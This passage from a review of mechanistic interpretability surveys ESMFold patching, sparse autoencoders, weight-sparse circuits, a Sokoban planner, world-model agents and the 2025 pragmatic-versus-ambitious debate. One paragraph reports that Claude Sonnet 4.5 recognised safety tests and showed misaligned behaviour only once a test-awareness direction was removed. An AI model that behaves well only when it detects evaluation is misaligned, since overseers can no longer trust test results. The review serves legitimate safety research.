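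Lu and colleagues then changed the pair vectors to place residues on opposite sides of a future hairpin 5.5 ångströms apart, the usual spacing. The distances shrank and hairpins formed, most often when they made the change in the middle to late blocks. The experiment shows that the direction can control distance. It is weaker evidence about how the trunk uses ordinary values, because the researchers moved the vectors by 20 standard deviations, far outside their normal range.

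### The structure module

If z is a pair vector, the probe estimates distance as

w · z + b.

Multiplying z by a number c changes this to c(w · z) + b. If the structure module uses z as a distance map, a larger c should produce a larger protein. Lu and colleagues tried values of c from 0 to 2 on 600 proteins, and the predicted structures grew and shrank with c. In ESMFold, the average distance between residues changed by about 15 ångströms over this range. Scaling the residue vectors made no detectable difference.

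This test can miss effects that leave the average distance unchanged. Lu and colleagues got the same result in Boltz-1, but Jedryszek and colleagues later showed that the residue vectors do matter in that model. Adding a "helix" direction to these vectors at the end of the trunk raised the share of residues in helices by about 4 percentage points.

Distances also can't be the whole explanation. A protein and its mirror image have the same distances between residues, but alpha helices in nature almost always coil to the right. The structure module must get this handedness from something else in its input or apply it as a fixed rule. The scaling experiment doesn't show which of these it does, or how it calculates coordinates.

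### Gaps between the explanations

Researchers have used interventions to test a link at each stage, but each test followed a different property: hydrophobicity from the language model to the structure, charge from residues to pairs, and distance from pairs to coordinates. None followed one property all the way through, and the tests mostly checked whether a change had an effect in the expected direction. Nobody has combined them into a program that predicts each interface from the one before, so we can't calculate an error rate for the chain as Palumbo and colleagues did for the 2-SAT transformer.

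The link from the language model to the trunk is the least certain. Patching the language model's vectors rarely produced a hairpin, but patching the residue vectors at the start of the trunk often did. One possible reason is that ESMFold also uses the target's amino-acid sequence directly, which would conflict with the donor's vectors.

Patching the whole trunk produced more hairpins than replacing the amino acids themselves with the donor's. The patched trunk may therefore contain combinations of values that no real sequence would produce. ESMFold gave the patched structures low confidence scores, and a method for finding sequences that fold into a given structure failed on them. The patches show what the later blocks can do with such values, which may differ from what they do with natural proteins.

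### Names for thousands of trunk features

To describe the trunk in much more detail, Liu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders at five blocks and had a language model name 8,567 features from examples of where each was active. Excluding ambiguous categories, 91% of the pair features had geometric names, compared with 57% of the residue features.

The researchers checked these names against measured structures. Pair features with names about beta strands predicted strand pairing (AUROC 0.938) better than helix contacts (0.839). Features with names about helices predicted helix contacts (0.989) better than strand pairing (0.737). Random groups of the same size scored below 0.7 on both. These results support the broad categories, but not necessarily the exact wording of each name.

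Liu and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each feature influences features in later blocks, then tested some of these connections by removing the earlier feature. For residue features, the removal changed the later feature 1.42 times as much as a closely matched control did, but it had the larger effect in only 62% of cases. For pair features, the ratio was 1.64, and the removal had the larger effect in 88% of cases.

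They also report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the connections. This figure comes from matching keywords, so it is less impressive than it sounds. A connection from a leucine feature to a pair feature counts as supported if the pair feature's name contains, for example, "helix", "core" or "long-range". We would need the rate for randomly paired names to know whether 73% is high. Even a high rate wouldn't show that the connections describe the model accurately, since a model can use shortcuts that have no basis in biochemistry.

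### Recycling the output

So far we have treated ESMFold as a chain of three modules, but it normally runs the trunk and the structure module several times. After each pass, it returns the residue vectors, the pair vectors and the distances in the predicted structure to the start of the trunk. This is called recycling. If e is the language model's output, t the trunk's two sets of vectors and c the predicted coordinates, then

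tₙ₊₁ = trunk(e, tₙ, cₙ) and cₙ₊₁ = structure(tₙ₊₁).

Because the model recycles its outputs, the second module's input includes the third module's output. Unrolling this loop restores forward order, but with the usual three recycles, the chain has 192 trunk blocks instead of 48.

The blocks may also do different work on each pass. On the first pass, the pair vectors start with only sequence positions, and the early blocks add properties such as charge. On the second pass, the pair vectors already contain a whole predicted structure, so the early blocks might correct its distances instead of preparing to predict them.

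Lu and colleagues switched recycling off, reasoning that it matters little for short proteins. But their patching targets had 100 to 400 residues, and they found that the structures of proteins with more than 100 residues keep changing over several recycles. Their account of early and late blocks therefore describes the first pass and may not fully explain the final prediction.

Liu and colleagues found that after one recycle, the residue vectors at every block they studied were almost identical to their final values (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so one explanation might cover all the later passes. But this comparison leaves out the pair vectors, which hold most of the geometry. Liu and colleagues also trained their autoencoders on vectors from after the first pass, so combining their features with Lu and colleagues' stages mixes evidence from different passes. Repeating the patching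 experiments on the second pass would show whether the two accounts are consistent.

### OpenFold and Boltz-1

Lu and colleagues repeated their experiments on OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, and on Boltz-1, which has a design similar to AlphaFold 3. Both take a set of related protein sequences as input instead of using a language model like ESM-2, so only the explanations from the trunk onward can apply to them. In both models, residue patches worked early, distances were readable late with an R² of about 0.9, and scaling the pair vectors changed the size of the structure.

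Boltz-1 is especially informative because, unlike the other models, it passes information from residues to pairs only in four blocks before the main trunk. After that, information passes only from pairs to residues. Nothing in the main trunk should therefore overwrite a patch to the pair vectors, and such patches worked across nearly the whole trunk instead of only in the late blocks. Steering charge had a smaller effect in Boltz-1 than in the other models.

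The same design may explain a result from Jedryszek and colleagues. Their probe on Boltz-1's residue vectors identified strands well, with an F1 score of 0.78, but adding the probe's direction to those vectors didn't create strands at any of the 13 layers tested. This is probably because strands form in pairs, and a change to the residue vectors can't reach the pair vectors in this part of the model. Lu and colleagues did create hairpins in Boltz-1 by changing the pair vectors, which fits this explanation.

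The models even use similar pair vectors. Lu and colleagues found linear maps, much like the map A from earlier, that translate the other models' pair vectors into ESMFold's, and patched the translated vectors into ESMFold. At the best block, patches from ESMFold itself worked about 22% of the time, those from OpenFold about 15%, and those from Boltz-1 about 10%. A description of one model's late pair vectors may partly apply to another's, although all these experiments involved only small helix and hairpin regions.

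### PairSAE

Researchers who name residue and pair features separately then have to connect the two vocabularies. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) instead trained a sparse autoencoder with one shared set of features for both, using Boltz-2, a later model that also predicts how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. At one layer, individual features matched 29.1% of the biological annotations with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 0.8% for single neurons in a version of ESM-2. But the neurons are a weak baseline and come from a different model.

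The method has a more basic limitation. It reconstructs the vector for a pair by adding a contribution from each residue:

zᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ + bⱼ.

Suppose a hairpin brings residue 1 into contact with residue 4, and residue 2 with residue 3, and one number in z is 1 for pairs in contact and 0 for other pairs. If z were an exact sum, z₁₄ + z₂₃ would equal z₁₃ + z₂₄, because both would equal a₁ + a₂ + b₃ + b₄. But z₁₄ + z₂₃ is 2 and z₁₃ + z₂₄ is 0. The shared features therefore can't fully reconstruct the kind of relation that makes pair vectors useful.

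Migliorini and colleagues also used 291 of the features to predict Boltz-2's own estimates of binding strength, with an R² of 0.528 on a separate test set. Most of the top predictors were active on the small molecules, which have few annotations, so the researchers couldn't name them. They didn't test whether changing the features would change the estimates.

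## How much of any model has been explained this way

Nobody has linked explanations of all of ESMFold's components into a chain from the sequence to the structure. Liu and colleagues labelled thousands of the model's features, and Lu and colleagues traced one behaviour, the formation of a hairpin, through several components. Researchers have also labelled many components and traced some behaviours in other large models, but the complete chains described so far are for small networks that do one narrow task.

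Researchers can label many of a model's components without explaining much about them. Gauderis and colleagues define a complete interpretation as one that gives every component an explanation a person can understand. They also require each explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct roughly what its component computes. Otherwise "a mathematical function" would count as an explanation of any component. A label such as "dog heads" is more informative, but nobody could calculate a neuron's output from it.

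### Labels for neurons, heads and weights

The early work on InceptionV1 labelled the neurons of five layers and explained some of them, such as the curve detectors, down to the weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) calls the labelling very thorough but notes that the weight-level explanation covers only a small part of the network.

In 2023, OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron, wrote a short label, and then predicted the neuron's activations from the label alone. The closer the predictions came to the real activations, the higher the label's score, up to a maximum of 1. OpenAI labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL this way, but only a little over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

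In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to survey all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. They estimated that about nine in ten heads do several unrelated things, so a single label per head would usually be wrong or incomplete.

The dictionaries of 2025 and 2026 are much larger. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder of 2025, built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, and Steerling-8B has about 133,000 concepts. Nobody can check that many labels by hand, so the accuracy of automatic labels matters.

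*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests this for single weights. The researchers set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote a short program to pick out such places. For example, one weight in a model trained on simple stories matters mostly near words like "called" and "shouted".

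To score a description, the researchers remove the weight everywhere, then restore it only where the description applies. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's prediction error by 0.010, and restoring it in the described places leaves an increase of 0.002. The description then recovers

1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8

of the weight's effect. The researchers also restore the weight only in the other places, which should recover very little. If that leaves an increase of 0.009, it recovers 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. Without this last condition, "everywhere" would get a perfect score for any weight.

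The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs of four models and measured how many had a description that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the description | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
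| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Some descriptions of the dense models appear accurate on the text they came from, but almost none remain accurate across ten new samples. A survey that scored descriptions only on their original text could therefore greatly overestimate how much of a dense model it had explained.

The sparse models do much better, particularly on the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of which pass the strictest test. Most of their nonzero weights still fail it, though some of these have so little effect that their scores are mostly noise. The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero, since those need no explanation. Even a good description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so someone with a correct description of every weight still couldn't predict the values at the next interface.

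### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph follows one behaviour through many components, but only on one prompt. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement and depends on which prompts they chose. Even a successful graph shows only part of what happens on its prompt, since it contains error nodes and takes the attention patterns as given.

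Gao and colleagues note that a transcoder also provides one set of connections between features that applies to every prompt, but these connections are so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clear circuit. Graphs of many individual prompts may therefore cover many behaviours without providing rules that hold for all inputs.

In later work from 2025, Kamath and colleagues began to explain the attention patterns too. Their method calculates how features at two tokens interact to determine how strongly a head attends from one token to the other. Gao and colleagues consider this real progress, but say it doesn't usually produce simple attention circuits because the relevant information is in superposition across several heads.

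### Circuits in sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues' own circuits each cover a whole task instead of one prompt. The team found circuits for 20 tasks automatically but interpreted only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each of the three took a researcher about a day. Two are the circuits for quotation marks and brackets. The third tracks whether a variable in a Python program holds a set or a string, which determines whether the code should continue with ".add" or "+=".

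Suppose the variable's name is "current". The circuit works in two steps:

1. Where the program gives the variable its first value, an attention head copies the name "current" onto the token for that value.
2. When the name appears again later, another head searches for a token marked "current" and copies the type of value from there.

The circuit uses seven channels in two heads. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account than of the one for quotation marks, and they present it as an example of a circuit that people can only partly interpret.

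While searching for each circuit, Gao and colleagues had already checked that it could do the task with everything else frozen. They also removed only the circuit, and the model then did the task badly. Besides the error on long lists, their explanation of the bracket circuit predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average and make a simple list look nested. When they added such a comment, the model closed a simple list with two brackets.

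These are strong results for single tasks, but each task is only a choice between two possible next tokens in a short piece of code. Gao and colleagues think freezing values at their average is too weak a test for full confidence, and would like to use some form of causal scrubbing. They have not yet been able to train interpretable sparse models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

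### Planning in a Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to explaining a whole agent from input to output. The network they studied plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and it helps to plan ahead.

The network has an encoder that reads a picture of the board, three recurrent layers that run three times for every move, and a small MLP that chooses the action. The recurrent layers pass on 96 channels, each a map with one number per square. The researchers found that many of these channels store the plan directly. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. They labelled 75 of the 96 channels.

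The explanation starts at the encoder, which has two layers and no non-linear function. The researchers could therefore multiply its weights by the weights applied to its output, without the error that skipping a ReLU can cause. This gives a single filter from the picture to a channel, which is exact except near the edges of the board. For some "right" channels, the filter activates squares just to the right of a box and just to the left of a target, so the plan has a starting point at each end.

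The recurrent layers then build the rest of the path:

1. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker ones let it turn a corner.
2. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path. These values also spread back along it and erase the steps that led to the obstacle, so that another path can form.
3. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.
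4. Another group of channels picks out the next move and passes it to the MLP.

To test the labels, the researchers erased the information that channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing it from the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing the stored information from a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%.

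The researchers also changed the values in a channel to make the agent take a different action. This table shows how often they succeeded:

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes | 86.3% |
| Channels for the path of the agent | 53.2% |
| Directions from an earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Directions from an earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% |

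The score for the agent's path is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test included all moves. The probes did worse than the channels, both for boxes and for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

In the most impressive test, the researchers used the rules to change what the network could do. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as large, so that longer paths would remain stable, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. They also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained separately.

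Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues call their explanation partial. They couldn't label 21 channels, and erasing the channels that don't hold paths still did some harm. Their account of the weights also relies on averages over many filters, and individual filters often differ from the general pattern. The experiments show that each step has the expected effect, but unlike the axioms for the 2-SAT transformer, they don't give an error rate for the whole chain.

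### Agents with a world model

The Sokoban network learned without an explicit world model, but the weights that extend paths contain part of one because they encode where a push moves a box. Agents like the driving agent have a separate dynamics component that predicts what happens next. Explaining such an agent from input to output would mean explaining its encoder, its dynamics component and the policy that chooses its actions.

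Zhang has examined IRIS's encoder, which turns each frame into 16 tokens, and its dynamics model, a ten-layer transformer that predicts the tokens that follow. In Breakout, a linear probe on the encoder predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83. A probe on the best transformer layer reached only 0.85, so locating the ball happens mostly in the encoder. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models how things change over time, which a probe on single frames can't show.

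The probes also recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but so did probes on the raw pixels, so these two results are weak evidence of what the model has learned. The results for the ball are better evidence, because probes on the raw pixels gave an R² below 0, which is worse than always guessing the average position. The probes recovered the ball's vertical position less accurately, with an R² of 0.58.

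In DIAMOND, which generates frames by gradually removing noise, a linear probe read the ball's horizontal position best from the narrow middle of the network, with an R² of 0.81. In one later layer, a linear probe failed but a more flexible one reached 0.91. A researcher who used only linear probes would have wrongly concluded that this layer no longer contained the ball's position.

When Zhang shifted IRIS's hidden states along the probes' directions, the size of the shift correlated with the change in the predictions at 0.96 or higher. However, a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. The test would be more convincing if shifting the hidden states left along the "ball" direction made the model predict a ball further left. The experiments also stop before the policy, so they don't show which of this information the agent uses to choose its actions.

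WorldModelLens, software by Challagundla and colleagues, could make such a study easier, because it can change a value and replay a recorded sequence to show how the predicted future differs. It also has an adapter for Ha and Schmidhuber's design. But the tool is at an early stage, and some of its adapters rebuild a model's architecture without loading the published weights.

Challagundla and colleagues studied only one model in depth, I-JEPA, which learns from images and has no policy. They compared how much attention each image patch received with how much it contributed to the model's prediction. In three of the four layers, they found no clear relationship. Explaining I-JEPA's predictions by its attention would therefore often identify the wrong patches.

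Another obstacle is that the dynamics component may predict the world inaccurately, as MuZero's did over longer simulations. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) warn in *world2vec* that a world model can support good control without accurately capturing how its environment works, which limits what people can learn by interpreting it. They trained a world model on observations and actions, without rewards, and report that it reproduces the true dynamics over long horizons. Their tests include 71 attractors, the patterns of motion that physical and mathematical systems settle into.

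A model like this might be easier to explain, because its hidden states would correspond more closely to quantities scientists have already named. The policy would still need to be explained. None of these projects has explained an encoder, a learned world model and a policy together.

### Coverage by model

The table includes the main examples, with labelled models first, then traced behaviours and partial chains, and complete chains at the end.

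| Model | Size | What researchers explained | How they tested it | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 1,056 neurons in the first five layers | Labels for neurons, rules for curve detectors | Drawings, photographs, handwritten weights | Most weights and later layers |
| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | One label per neuron | Predicting activations from labels | How neurons combine; most labels scored poorly |
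| GPT-2 small | 144 attention heads | Roles of each head | Mostly by reading examples | MLPs, most interactions between heads |
| IRIS and DIAMOND | Ten-layer transformer; image-denoising network | Game state in the hidden states | Probes, and shifts of hidden states in IRIS | How the models compute it, policies |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Single behaviours on single prompts | Changes to features | Attention patterns, error nodes, most prompts |
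| Sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Three circuits by hand | Freezing or removing components | Everything outside the chosen tasks |
| ESMFold | 3-billion-parameter language model, 48 trunk blocks, structure module | Some steps in each module | Probes, patching, changes to features | Links between the explanations, calculation of coordinates |
| Sokoban network | 96 channels in three recurrent layers | 75 channels and the main planning rules | Erasing and changing channels, four other networks | 21 channels, exceptions to the rules |
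| 2-SAT transformer | Two blocks | The whole chain, in three steps | Four axioms | Details of the first block's MLP |
| Modular-addition transformer | One block | The whole chain, in three steps | Four axioms | Exact values at the second interface |

The sizes in the table aren't directly comparable, and it can't give a percentage explained for each model because that would depend on whether one counts neurons, weights or behaviours, and on how accurate an explanation has to be to qualify. Still, the models with complete chains are by far the simplest in the table. A general-purpose language model has to handle far more kinds of input than a network that only adds two numbers.

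### The pragmatic case

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose a concrete safety problem, find a task that measures progress on it, and start with the simplest method that might work.

The team was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Dictionaries of features still have large approximation errors, and models that are interpretable by design show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. When an experimenter removes a component, other parts of the model may also compensate, an effect called self-repair, which makes the component seem less important than it was. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so explaining a single run of the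 network accounts for less of what they do.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders strongly influenced this decision. It spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. But it couldn't tell how low the error needed to be or what lowering it would make possible. The team had also predicted that a probe built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

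The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an existing set of safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers computed a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction.

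Nobody had to explain how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, let alone explain the model's components in order, so the example is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful. It is weaker evidence about the remaining risk, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem and may have had side effects.

### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which can immediately show a programmer how many of their assumptions are wrong, and simpler methods to printing a few values and guessing the rest. He also expects a real understanding of why a safety method works to be more useful for future models, or at least to give some warning before the method fails.

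Gao thinks the field already has good ways to measure progress. One is to replace a model's activations with the values predicted from explanations of them and see how much worse the model performs. On the strictest versions of such tests, he writes, every existing method scores zero. He sees this as a reason to keep going, because there is so much room to improve.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the circuits in sparse transformers with a 2022 circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. The circuits in sparse transformers explain tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer work, because sparse transformers are trained under a constraint that makes them easier to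 read. His next goal is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

A commenter objected that no person could fully understand a large model, because it has absorbed too much detail about the world. Answering one question at a time wouldn't solve this, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change it. This is a serious objection to complete chains of explanations, because a later component may use something that the explanation of an earlier one left out. It matters less to someone who accepts a measured error rate instead of certainty.

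The two sides are closer than the titles of their posts suggest. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that complete reverse engineering could work, and describes it as one bet among several. The commenter who called full understanding unattainable also wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue. The two sides disagree about how to judge the work. The pragmatic team wants evidence that reverse engineering helps with practical tasks, while Gao wants stricter tests of whether the explanations are true.

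Explaining a model from input to output requires Gao's kind of test, because an approximation can be accurate enough for steering the model but too inaccurate for the next explanation to build on. Passing the test wouldn't show that a complete explanation was worth the effort, though, and practical tasks are a reasonable way to find that out.

Other critics worry about incentives. One commenter on the pragmatic post argued that researchers who must justify their work by its expected impact will miss important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability has to compete with simpler methods, the work that survives will be whatever outperforms them, even if it produces no understanding. *Scalable End-to-End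 Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both posts, credits the pragmatic side with keeping research tied to real behaviour and data but argues that each side misses something.

### Results since the dispute

Some of the newest work on frontier models fits the pragmatic approach. The natural language autoencoders of 2026, for example, describe activations of Claude Opus 4.6 but don't explain how one component computes its output from another's. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* uses them as an example of a method that falls short, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the description may be invented. The first complaint is fair and the second is partly right, but experiments with edited descriptions show that some of the content is real.

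Among the more ambitious work, the study of single weights tests sparse models more strictly than earlier tests of their circuits did, and shows how far the models still are from being completely explained. Parameter decomposition has moved from toy models to a small language model. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations an ambitious bet, and plans to use them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour.

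Much work also remains on very small models. In January 2026, a post called *AlgZoo* presented a set of models that researchers had not yet interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with about 117 million in GPT-1.
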